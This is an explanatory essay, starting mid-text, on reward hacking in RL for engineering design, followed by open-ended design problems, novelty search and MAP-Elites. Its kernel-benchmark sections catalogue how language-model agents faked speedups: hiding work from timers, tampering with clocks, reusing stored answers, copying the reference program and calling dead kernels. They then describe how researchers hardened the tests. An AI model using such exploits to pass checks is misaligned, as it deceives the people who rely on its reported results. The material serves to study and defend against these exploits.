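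$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the result worse.

One example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen, but it never gives a worse set of rooms a higher score than a better one. It is therefore safe for a robot that always cleans the same rooms.

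The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, while another cleans all three rooms 40% of the time and does nothing otherwise. The proxy gives them average scores of 1 and 0.8, but their true averages are 1 and 1.2, so it ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any random policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the real goal does and those that give every policy the same score.

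Since nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, the definition can't tell an engineer which ones are dangerous. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition needs a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition as a formula. It applies to proxies that correlate with the real goal under some reference policy, and it calls such a proxy hackable if

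$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy with the highest proxy score. In design, the reference policy could be the company's existing method, so hacking would mean that optimisation left the company worse off than before.

That threshold misses some exploits that matter in engineering. If the task is to write a faster program and the model submits a copy of the old one, nothing gets worse, but the model has earned a reward for no work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) cover this case in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* by calling a test hackable if an agent can earn full reward without genuinely doing what the instructions ask.

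### Why a stronger search finds rare faults

If one in 10,000 of the designs that a policy proposes triggers a fault in the evaluator, a search of 100 designs has a 1% chance of including one that does. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 designs, and a search of 100,000 will almost certainly include one.

Training then makes designs that exploit the fault more common. If one of 16 sampled designs gets a falsely high score and the other 15 tie, GRPO gives that design an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, the largest possible in a group of 16. The policy then proposes similar designs more often, and they also score highly. Random measurement noise does less harm because a lucky score usually doesn't recur when the policy proposes the same design again.

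Good early results don't show that a proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy score and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. A better optimiser can also produce a new kind of behaviour. Half-Cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner used to test RL algorithms. In a 2021 experiment by Zhang et al., it learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

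In 2002, Bird and Layzell described an older case from evolutionary search in real hardware. An evolved circuit was supposed to generate its own oscillating signal, but it instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. The circuit depended on equipment in the room, so a test in another building would have exposed the flaw. The tangled mesh in the extrusion-die study is a more recent example from engineering.

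### How GPU programs fake their speed

Researchers have studied exploits most closely in GPU *kernels*, small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks, gives a model a reference program for each operation, written with the machine-learning library PyTorch. The model has to write a faster replacement. The test compares the two programs' outputs on random inputs, then divides the reference program's running time by the replacement's to get the *speedup*.

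Most exploits fall into a few groups. A program can do work that the timer doesn't measure, for example by placing it in a separate GPU queue, or by returning a placeholder that computes its value only when the checker reads it. It can compute in lower precision and convert the result back at the end. It can store the answer from the correctness check and return it during the timed runs. It can also call the program it was supposed to replace, or tamper with the timer.

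In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), Lin, Modi and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia counted how often language-model agents exploited the test. They had the agents speed up operations taken from 124 AI models and organized into a benchmark of 235 tasks. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | 259 | 6.4% |
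| Tampering with the clock | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work in a separate queue | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused answers | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other kinds | 29 | 0.7% |

The table omits calls to the original program because these agents were allowed to use PyTorch's own operations. The share for reduced precision depends on which reductions the researchers allow. Lin and colleagues accept lower precision if the inputs and outputs keep their formats and the errors stay within tight limits. The true rate could be higher, because the total includes only what the checks caught, or lower, if some rejections were mistaken.

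These agents searched with feedback, and the project did not train them on the results. An undetected exploit could still have spread, because each round of agents could build on the accepted programs from the previous round.

### Repairing the test during training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model on all 250 KernelBench tasks, with speedup as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) put work in a queue that the timer did not measure. The reported speedup was 18-fold, although the programs were no faster than before. Prompt instructions were not enough to prevent this, so the researchers changed the test to wait for every queue to finish before stopping the timer. They also began to reject placeholders after GitHub users spotted that exploit.

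During training, another language model examined any program whose reward had jumped, along with the three most similar recorded exploits. The researchers also limited how far a single reward could rise above the average. With these changes, the average speedup was 3.12 times and the median 1.42. The median is more informative because a few very large speedups, up to 120 times, raised the average. The model was trained and tested on the same tasks, as Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUDA Agent*, so these figures don't show how well it would do on new ones.

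In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) mostly saw copying. Their early, smaller model submitted the reference program, or wrapped a faulty program in code that fell back on the reference when the new part failed. They responded by giving zero to any program that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations or a fallback. They also found a fault in the test that could let a program pass by accident when it had calculated only part of the output. The test ran the reference program first, and the new program could then receive the same memory with the correct answer still in it. Running the new program first fixed this.

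With a larger starting model and these checks, the share of tasks with at least one correct program in 16 attempts rose from 56% to 82%. The average speedup of the best attempt rose from 0.53 to 1.10.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes subtler versions of copying. Some programs contained a new kernel but never called it. Others called the original operation and then ran a new kernel that only added zero to the answer. The researchers' first check traces each program from its starting point and rejects it if the new kernel can't be reached. A kernel that adds zero still passes because the program does run it. A copy of GPT-5 then judges the programs that remain.

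After training, GPT-5 wrote correct programs for 77.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, up from 43.7%, and beat PyTorch's compiler on 21.8%, up from 14.8%. Tehrani and colleagues give no exploit rates before and after, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed. A judge from the same model family may also share the trained model's blind spots.

Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried to close the known loopholes in advance. They locked the test files, blocked calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions, checked each program on five random inputs, repeated the timings and gave the model no web access. They also removed training tasks whose output hardly depended on the input, because a program could pass those without doing the calculation.

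### Limiting what an exploit can earn

Dai and colleagues also replaced speedup with a stepped reward. A wrong program gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. A program that takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch gets 2, and one that also beats PyTorch's compiler by that margin gets 3. Tehrani and colleagues use a smooth curve that levels off at 1, while Baronio and colleagues add 0.3 to the speedup of every correct program. The table applies each formula to four programs, assuming no check catches the exploit and the speedup is the same against every baseline.

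| Program | Kevin | GPT-5 study | CUDA Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Copy of the reference (speedup 1) | 1.30 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Genuine speedup of 1.06 | 1.36 | 0.56 | 3 |
| False speedup of 18 | 18.30 | 1.00 | 3 |

Kevin's formula rewards the false speedup more than 13 times as much as the genuine one, while the stepped reward gives it nothing extra. But a false speedup of 1.06 also gets the full 3 points, so the stepped reward removes the incentive only for exploits that produce very large false speedups.

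The stepped reward helped for other reasons too. When Dai and colleagues trained with raw speedup instead, the model beat the compiler on 60.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% for the stepped reward. They explain that raw speedup gives too much weight to outliers and easy tasks. The experiment measured speed and correctness, so it doesn't show whether the stepped reward led to fewer exploits.

### Do models exploit the test because they can't solve the task?

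Baronio and colleagues argue that reward hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model. The way GRPO calculates advantages supports this. If 15 of 16 sampled programs fail and the last is a copy of the reference, only the copy earns a positive reward, and GRPO gives it the maximum advantage, 3.9. Limiting the reward would not help, because the copy would get 3.9 for any positive score. If the other 15 programs were all correct with a speedup of 1.1, the copy would score lowest and get an advantage of −3.9.

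However, the model's own programs have to score higher than a copy of the reference as well as solve the task. Before training, 11% of the larger model's attempts on the test tasks produced a correct program, and the average speedup was 0.08, counting failures as zero. The correct programs therefore ran at roughly 0.7 times the reference's speed and would have scored about 1.0, below the 1.3 for a copy. After training, 46% of attempts were correct and the average speedup was 0.40, which implies a speedup of about 0.9 and a reward of about 1.2 for the correct programs. Copying would still have scored higher on average, so the ban on copying probably mattered at least as much as the model's ability.

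The larger model still found loopholes. In tasks that required merging several operations into one program, it merged the simple ones and left the slow, valuable one to PyTorch. The comparison between the two models is also weak evidence, because the researchers tightened the checks in addition to changing the model, and they don't report how often each model exploited loopholes.

Lack of ability is a poor explanation for exploits that fake speed. Before Li and colleagues began to reward speed, their model could already write working programs for 247 of the 250 tasks, yet a third of the programs it wrote afterward exploited the way run time was measured. A false speedup of 18 earns a higher reward than a true speedup of 1.4, however capable the model is. A stronger starting model should reduce copying, but the timing measurement would still need to be fixed.

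### Attacking the evaluator before training

Finding a fault in the test takes the least work before a policy has learned to exploit it. An engineer can start by manually choosing designs that ought to fail and scoring them: an unchanged copy of the reference, a program that does nothing, a bracket with zero thickness, or two parts that occupy the same space. If any of these scores well, the test has a fault.

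Zhong and colleagues automate the search for exploits with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task, and a fixer changes the test to block each successful attack. A solver then attempts the task as intended, and the change is kept only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. When a fix applies to a part of the test that other tasks share, those tasks can reuse it.

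The researchers used a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, to harden the tests, and then had stronger models attack the tests without hints. KernelBench tasks share one test, so the researchers measured results on a single task, matrix multiplication. Terminal Bench is a set of varied command-line tasks.

| Test | Attacker | Successful attacks | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% before, 0% after | 98% before, 98% after |
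| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% before, 0% after | 90% before, 92% after |
| Terminal Bench, 77 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% before, 17% after | 76% before, 65% after |

A test that rejects everything stops every attack, so the share of honest programs it accepts matters as well as the share of attacks it stops. For KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the solver with the reference program to save time. The reference never used the standard way of loading a custom kernel, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method, and the final test rejected every honest program until a further repair relaxed the test. Relaxing a test can reopen old loopholes. When the researchers applied the same repair to a version from halfway through the process, Gemini's attack success rate rose from 0% to 61%. An engineer should therefore attack the test again after every change.

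Letting the hacker read the test's code makes the search more thorough. One hacker with this access noticed that the speedup was a ratio, slowed down the reference program, and got a reported speedup of 93,862. No hacker found this trick in 49 attempts without access. A training run could still find this trick without access, because it makes thousands of attempts, and an exploit that is found in one attempt in 100 has a 61% chance of being missed in 49.

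This step misses whatever the attacker doesn't think of. Some faults also can't be fixed within the test. One Terminal Bench task requires overwriting a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

### Checks during and after training

The regular second measurement that reveals a poor proxy can also expose exploits, if it doesn't affect the reward. For a kernel, this can mean running it in a complete AI system, as *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does. The benchmark times the whole system's response, so work hidden in another queue either lengthens the response or finishes too late and makes the output wrong. Reusing stored answers also soon makes the output wrong. A second test can't reveal faults that it shares with the first, such as a simulator's incorrect material data. It also loses its value if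 engineers keep adjusting the training until the designs pass, because the search then starts to fit the second test too.

Someone also has to look at the top designs. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows a program that included a new kernel to satisfy a format check, never called it, and skipped the real calculation under the test's default settings. A reader can spot this quickly, but the score only reflects the program's speed. Lin and colleagues have people review every program that might become a new baseline. Inspection fails when the reviewer can't understand the design, and some of their submissions hid machine code inside long strings of text. Inspecting only the top designs also misses modest exploits further down the ranking, which still influence the policy, so a few average designs are worth inspecting too.

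A sudden jump in the score needs an explanation before training continues. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on another GPU whenever a speedup exceeded 3 or was more than twice the previous record, and accepted it only if the results agreed within 10%. This catches a temporary hardware disturbance, but a program that exploits a flaw in the timing method will show the same false speedup on another GPU timed the same way. Some jumps are real improvements, as in a KernelBench task where the reference program multiplies by a matrix that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Li and colleagues' model scaled each row instead of doing the full multiplication, which made the program 64 times as fast.

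Physical limits give a stricter check. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest possible running time for each task:

$$T_{\text{min}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{calculations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

In one task, the GPU has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds, and do about 54 billion calculations, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. If the reported time is below 0.06 milliseconds, either the program or the estimate is wrong. The estimate can be wrong because it ignores the values in the data, which sometimes allow a legitimate shortcut. Mechanical designs have similar limits. A steel rod that carries 10,000 newtons at an allowable stress of 200 newtons per square millimetre needs a cross-section of at least 50 mm², so a rod that passes with 30 mm² probably exploits a fault in the simulation. These limits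 don't catch small exploits. If the limit is 50 microseconds and a program that takes 100 hides a quarter of its work from the timer, the reported time of 75 is still above the limit and looks like a real improvement.

The last step is to retest the winning design independently, with different test code, a fresh start and new inputs, preferably run by people who did not build the original test. If a program gives wrong answers for 1% of inputs, a check with five random inputs misses the error 95% of the time, while a check with 1,000, the number Li and colleagues used, would almost never miss it. For a physical product, retesting means building the part and loading it somewhere other than the original test bench. A retest can't show that a design violates a requirement that both tests omit, and it comes too late to change what the policy has learned. If the winner fails, the runner-up may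 well rely on the same exploit, because the same training produced it.

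## Designing when the goal is not known in advance

Repairing an evaluator helps only if the engineer knows what the design should achieve. Many projects start without that knowledge. People call these projects *open-ended*, but they also use the word for tasks with a clear goal that many different designs could meet. For example, a catapult, a sling or a spring might work for "Throw this boulder as far as possible", and RL can still use distance as a fixed measure of success. RL has no fixed measure for "Help people get across the river", because the people who ask for it may not know what they want until they have seen some proposals, so the goal can change.

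### A fixed goal and many possible machines

The boulder task comes from BesiegeField, a test environment that Zhang, Huang and colleagues built on the video game *Besiege* (*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, 2025). A language model receives a task and a list of 27 parts, including wheels, hinges, springs, counterweights and powered rotating blocks. It writes a program that starts from one block and adds parts one at a time, specifying the existing part and face that each new one attaches to. The game then simulates the machine. Powered parts switch on at fixed times, so the score depends on the machine's design rather than on anyone's skill at steering it.

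The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{valid}} \cdot P,$$

where the first factor is 1 if the game can assemble the machine without parts colliding, and 0 otherwise. In the driving task, P is the distance that the machine's first block travels in the target direction. In the throwing task, P is the boulder's maximum height multiplied by its maximum horizontal distance.

If the reward were distance alone, a machine could also score by carrying the boulder on a cart or pushing it so that it rolls. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a wall around the building area and set the reward to zero unless the boulder rises above 3 m. Without these rules, a boulder that rolled 40 m and never rose above 1 m would score 40, more than the 35 for a throw that reached a height of 5 m and a distance of 7 m.

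Multiplying by height also changes which throw is best. If a machine always releases the boulder at the same speed, and we ignore air resistance and the machine's height, the boulder goes farthest at 45°. But the product of height and distance is proportional to sin³θ cos θ, which is largest at 60°. A throw at 60° gets a 30% higher reward than one at 45° and lands 13% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, for 400 updates. They first trained some versions to imitate 9,982 machine programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A designer can build the best of many candidates and ignore the rest, so the researchers also tried an update rule based mainly on the best machine in each group. This rule worked best on the throwing task with groups of 64. The table shows results for 50 machines per model and task.

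| Training | Throwing: valid | Mean | Best | Driving: valid | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.06 | 2.41 | 46 | 4.97 | 19.10 |
| Imitation | 9 | 0.11 | 5.54 | 40 | 4.67 | 20.23 |
| RL | 12 | 0.13 | 5.92 | 41 | 3.72 | 24.08 |
| Imitation, then RL | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 | 42 | 5.05 | 45.72 |

RL raised the best score on both tasks but hardly changed the number of valid machines, and it didn't reliably raise the average. The best results also came from very few machines. On the throwing task, the fully trained model averaged 0.14 over 50 attempts, a total of 7 points, and nearly all of them came from one machine. On the driving task, excluding each model's best machine, the fully trained model averaged about 4.2 and the untrained model 4.7.

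The model trained on throwing built a vehicle that scored 43.70 on the driving task, almost matching the model trained on driving. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that training teaches more than task-specific tricks, but luck could also produce a high best score. If a model produces an outstanding machine once in 50 attempts on average, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it, so comparing two best scores is weak evidence. But the best score rose during training, which makes a real improvement more likely.

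The machines became more alike as training went on. The researchers sampled 20 throwing machines every 40 updates and counted how many parts they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one machine's assembly tree into another's. In a run that started from the untrained model, the average fell from 10.9 edits at update 40 to 2.4 at update 400. The average for 20 catapults built by human players was 15.7. Some of the fall could be due to the machines getting smaller, since smaller machines need fewer edits. Measures of overall shape fluctuated more but also suggested less variety by the end. The model mostly adjusted positions and supports and kept the same basic mechanism.

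Losing variety does no harm if throwing distance is the only goal and the policy has already found the best mechanism. It is a problem if the policy has converged on a mediocre mechanism, or if the customer later asks for a machine that fits through a gate.

A designer also learns little from a single number about what to change. In a test without RL, language models revised their throwing machines after seeing either the score alone or the score with details such as the boulder's path and any broken parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's machines averaged 15.7 with the details and 9.7 without them. OpenAI's o3 did better with the score alone, averaging 7.1, compared with 5.3 when it also saw the details.

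Zhang and colleagues also observed 57 people who had received a short introduction to the game. These people often switched between small repairs and complete redesigns, while the language-model agents tended to keep editing their first idea.

### Wicked problems

A designer may have to change the goal as well as the mechanism. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber distinguished *wicked* problems from *tame* ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. They wrote about public planning, including crime, poverty and motorway routes, and listed ten properties of wicked problems. The table applies five of these properties to a town that wants a footbridge so that children on a housing estate can reach a school across the river.

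| Property | In the footbridge project | What RL needs |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive statement of the problem | The trouble could be the river, the traffic on the road bridge or the location of the school | A reward written before training |
| Answers are better or worse, not right or wrong | Parents, cyclists and boat owners judge the same bridge differently | One ranking of the results |
| No final test | Effects on shops and traffic continue for decades | An evaluator that returns a result |
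| Every attempt has lasting consequences | The town can't build ten bridges and keep the best | Thousands of trials |
| No complete list of options | A ferry or a school bus might also work | A defined set of actions |

Few engineering tasks are this difficult throughout. Once the town has chosen a site and a type of bridge, calculating the thickness of the beams is a tame problem, and simulations can replace thousands of trial bridges. But the town can't use a simulation of the beams to decide whether it should have run a school bus instead of building a bridge.

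### Simon's case for breaking the problem up

In the same year, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, published a more optimistic account, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). It bears directly on Rittel and Webber's argument, though Simon was not replying to them. Simon lists six conditions for a well-structured problem. The most important for RL is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. Other conditions require that the solver can describe every situation and move it might consider, and that its predictions match the real world.

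Designing a house fails these conditions from the start. In Simon's account, the client mentions a number of rooms and a budget that is likely to grow. Nobody can list every material and structure that the architect might consider. Even a careful model of the house will miss some faults, such as doors that stick.

Simon answers that the architect never works on the whole problem at once. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, a roof and utilities, and the utilities into parts that include a heating system. When the architect reaches the heating system, they remember or look up the indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect. The task then has a clear test. Simon calls this kind of design problem well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large", and argues that the same is true of chess. Choosing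 one move can be a clear problem, but each reply from the opponent changes what the player has to solve next.

Large organisations divide design work in a similar way. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Senior officers set the speed, range, weapons and armour in general terms. Naval constructors drew an approximate hull, engineers placed the machinery, and other specialists placed the guns and torpedoes. Each group had a fairly clear task, but when the drawings came together, the requirements overlapped. A conference then decided which compromises would do the least damage.

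Simon concludes that ill-structured problems need no fundamentally new kind of artificial intelligence, but his conclusion applies to a system that combines a problem solver with a memory that keeps supplying new requirements and options. Ordinary RL provides only the problem solver, because its reward stays the same throughout training. A reward could guide the placing of the guns, but the navy could not use it to decide what to sacrifice when the guns and the boats don't both fit.

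Dividing the work also creates errors. Simon warns that a finished design may break a requirement it met at an earlier stage, and that designers may never think of some relevant criteria. For the footbridge, a policy that makes the deck cheaper by making it thicker could use up the space another engineer had left for flood water. The order of the steps also affects the result. An architect who starts with the front of a house will design a different house than an architect who starts with the rooms.

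Reed's *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* re-examines Simon's claim after more than 40 years of further research. Reed still describes the starting point, goal and intermediate stages of design problems as all incompletely specified.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

Dividing a problem into parts doesn't explain where a new goal comes from. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, observed designers forming new goals as they worked. Nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. They worked alone and thought aloud. An experimenter had information sheets on topics such as materials and passengers' opinions, and handed one over when a designer asked about its topic.

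No two designers interpreted the task in the same way. After 26 minutes, one thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the tracks. Shocked, the designer adopted the new goal of improving the toilets as well, and began to sketch a container that would suck in and compress all the waste. Another designer expanded the task from a bin to a whole system, including how the litter leaves the train, and later narrowed it to save time.

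The clearest example concerns newspapers. The sheets included, in different places, the facts that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, that passengers left some on the luggage racks, that cleaners complained about collecting them, and that the railway was considering recycling. All nine designers combined these facts into the idea of collecting newspapers separately. They then saw the problem as keeping newspapers out of the bins rather than emptying the bins, and revised their designs to match. Dorst and Cross call this *co-evolution*: a partial understanding of the problem suggests a partial solution, which then changes that understanding.

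A reward based on the original brief might have measured how much litter a bin holds. But a train with separate newspaper collection needs smaller bins, which that reward would have penalized.

Five design teachers, all practising designers, then marked the nine concepts from 1 to 10 on creativity, ergonomics and three other aspects, and gave each a separate overall mark. The designer who had considered the toilets received the highest mark for creativity (7.6) and the second-highest overall (6.6). The designer who had expanded and reduced the task came first overall (7.0). Creative concepts did not always do well overall. Another concept scored 6.8 for creativity but had the lowest overall mark (3.4).

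The study doesn't show that changing the brief made the designs better, because all nine designers changed it and no comparison group had to keep to the original. All nine also believed that the newspaper idea was original, although all 21 students in an earlier study with the same brief had thought of it too. Revising a problem can therefore lead designers to the same idea. Designers also revise problems outside the laboratory. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that a professional design team did so regularly, and that this was associated with expressions of uncertainty.

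### How a reward fixed on day one ranks the final options

Suppose the town's first brief asks for a cheap bridge and a short walk from the estate to the school. An engineer turns this into a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{\text{cost}}{\$10{,}000} - 3 \times \text{minutes of walking}$$

The first drawing (A) shows that the deck has to be so high above flood level that the bridge needs steps at both ends. A second design (B) replaces the steps with long ramps. While looking for a way to shorten the ramps, the engineer notices higher banks upstream, next to a bus stop, and draws a level bridge there (C). Parents who see the drawings point out that they can't push a pram up the steps. Other residents say they would use the upstream bridge to catch the bus. The town now wants a step-free bridge with the lowest cost per daily user.

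| Option | Cost | Walk to school | Day-one score | Daily users | Cost per daily user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planned site, steps | $400,000 | 5 min | 45 | 250 | $1,600, but not step-free |
| B: planned site, ramps | $600,000 | 7 min | 19 | 480 | $1,250 |
| C: upstream, level | $500,000 | 8 min | 26 | 700 | $714 |

The town chooses C, but A has by far the highest day-one score. If these three designs formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be 1.37 for A, −1.00 for B and −0.36 for C. Each update would make the policy less likely to propose C, the bridge that the town eventually wants. If the engineer had fixed the site in the simulation, the policy could not have proposed C at all.

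A method that kept cost and walking time as separate criteria and returned the Pareto front would also discard C, because A is better on both.

An engineer could fairly say that the original brief should have required step-free access. It was harder to foresee that bus passengers would matter, because nobody had a reason to count them until someone drew a bridge beside the bus stop.

### When a fixed goal blocks the way

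Even a fixed goal can be a poor guide. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that a score for closeness to the goal may fail to reward the intermediate steps that lead there. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls their fingers apart. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. The plate and tube in the CAD example posed the same difficulty, because the solid block lowered the score until the next step hollowed it out.

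Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores closeness to the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. For a new candidate x, the program finds the k most similar behaviours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones. It then averages the differences:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the i-th most similar behaviour. If the score exceeds a threshold, the candidate joins the archive, so repeating it later earns a low score.

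One experiment compared three ways of selecting simulated robots in a maze. In each, an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT designed the robot's neural network, starting with small networks and gradually adding connections. The first version rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. The second rewarded novelty, measured as the average squared distance from the robot's finishing point to the nearest points where earlier robots had finished. If the three nearest points were 2, 3 and 4 units away, the novelty score would be (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or about 9.7. The third version selected robots at random.

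| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials on the medium maze, compared with 56,334 for the closeness reward. The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and a robot has to move well away from the goal before reaching it. On that maze, the closeness reward did no better than random selection. Lehman and Stanley also report that novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked farther than those evolved for distance.

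The mazes are strong evidence that a sensible-looking reward can mislead a search, but the researchers designed them to have misleading dead ends. The remaining distance along the corridors would also be a better reward for a maze. Measuring that distance requires a map of the route, which an engineer facing a new design problem usually doesn't have.

Novelty search still needs a measure of novelty, and Lehman and Stanley write that, "like the fitness function, this measure must be fitted to the domain." They chose the robot's finishing position, which also determines whether it has solved the maze. When they instead used the closeness score, so that two robots counted as similar if they finished equally far from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. Measuring position coarsely did much less harm. With the maze divided into just 16 squares, the search took about three times as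 many trials but still found the goal.

The measure of novelty also has to limit how designs can differ. With two outer walls of the maze removed, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search nearly always failed. Bridge design has a similar problem, because many possible designs are new but useless, such as decks that loop back on themselves. Even in the closed maze, the program had to check whether each robot had reached the goal to know when to stop.

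### Keeping the best design of each kind

*Quality-diversity* methods search for designs that are both different and good. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few features in which designs should differ, and divide their ranges into a grid of cells.
2. Create some random designs. Measure each one's features and quality, and put it in the matching cell. If two designs belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
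3. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its design and change the copy slightly.
4. Measure the new design and find its cell.
5. Store the new design if that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

For the footbridge, the features could be the site and whether the bridge has steps, and the day-one score could measure quality. A, B and C would then be in different cells, so the search would keep all three.

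| | Steps | Step-free |
|---|---|---|
| Planned site | A, score 45 | B, score 19 |
| Upstream | Empty | C, score 26 |

Suppose the program copies A and moves it upstream. The new bridge costs $420,000 and involves an eight-minute walk, so it scores 34 and fills the empty cell. The program then gives C a lighter deck, which lowers the cost to $470,000 and raises the score to 29. The lighter bridge replaces C, although it still scores far below A. When the town changes its mind, it can choose a well-developed level bridge, even though the program never had any information about the bus passengers.

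That outcome depends on someone having chosen the site as a feature. If the features had been the material and the number of spans, and all three options were single-span steel bridges, they would have shared one cell and only A would have been kept. MAP-Elites therefore still requires engineers to anticipate what might matter. But it requires less foresight, since an engineer can suspect that the site will matter without knowing which site is better or how much the difference is worth.

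The grid also grows quickly as features are added. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. If each simulation takes an hour, testing one design in each of the million cells would take one machine 114 years. Engineers therefore have to choose a few features or use a coarse grid.

MAP-Elites normally creates new designs by making random changes, but an RL policy could propose them instead and earn a reward for filling or improving a cell. This resembles the reward for added hypervolume in the circuit study, except that that reward encourages variety only in the scored criteria. Zhang and colleagues recommend including structural diversity in the objective for machine design, but they have not yet tested such a reward.

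### Does final acceptance supply a reward?

If the town eventually accepts one bridge and rejects the rest, the accepted bridge could score 1 and the others 0, which would give RL a reward after all. The reward hypothesis concerns whether such a number can express the goal, and here one clearly can, at least for the bridges being considered.

The number arrives too late to guide the search that produced those options, because the town makes one decision, at the end, and training needs thousands of scores along the way. The decision also depends on what people have learned. The town would have accepted A on day one, but it rejects A after seeing C, although A has not changed. A reward could take this history into account, but a policy could learn from that reward only by going through many projects in which people saw proposals and changed their minds. A model trained on many designers' past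 choices might predict some of these decisions if the new project resembles the old ones.

A design can also be accepted without being successful. The town approves a bridge before anyone has walked across it, so a persuasive drawing can win approval for a bridge that few people later use.

As the objection says, the current criteria supply a score at any given moment, and RL can use that score until the criteria change. The computing time needed after each change then matters most. If training takes 10,000 simulations of an hour each, retraining takes 417 machine-days. Re-scoring an archive of 100 designs takes just over four machine-days, or almost no time if the new score uses saved results. A policy that takes the weights as an input, like Friedman and Fontaine's, can adapt to a new balance between cost and walking time, but not to a criterion that was missing during training.

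An engineer can therefore reserve RL for the parts of a project whose measure of success is likely to stay the same if the brief changes. A policy that sizes a bridge deck for any span and load would be as useful for C as for A. The town can still choose the site, and it can compare the best bridge of each kind before it settles on a goal.

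## Using human or model judgement as the reward

Nobody in the footbridge project could have written a formula for the bridge the town wanted, but people recognised it once they saw the drawings. Smaller versions of this problem are common in engineering. An experienced designer can tell that a drill handle will be awkward to hold, or that a robot's walk looks wrong, without being able to write down a measure of either.

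RL can still use such judgements if someone turns them into numbers. People can compare designs in pairs, and a network can learn to predict their choices. A model can score designs against written criteria, or a program can check them against explicit rules from experts. A person can also describe the goal in words and have a language model write the reward function.

### Learning from comparisons

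One tester's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, so researchers usually ask which of two designs is better. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects these choices to a hidden score R for each design:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)/\beta}}$$

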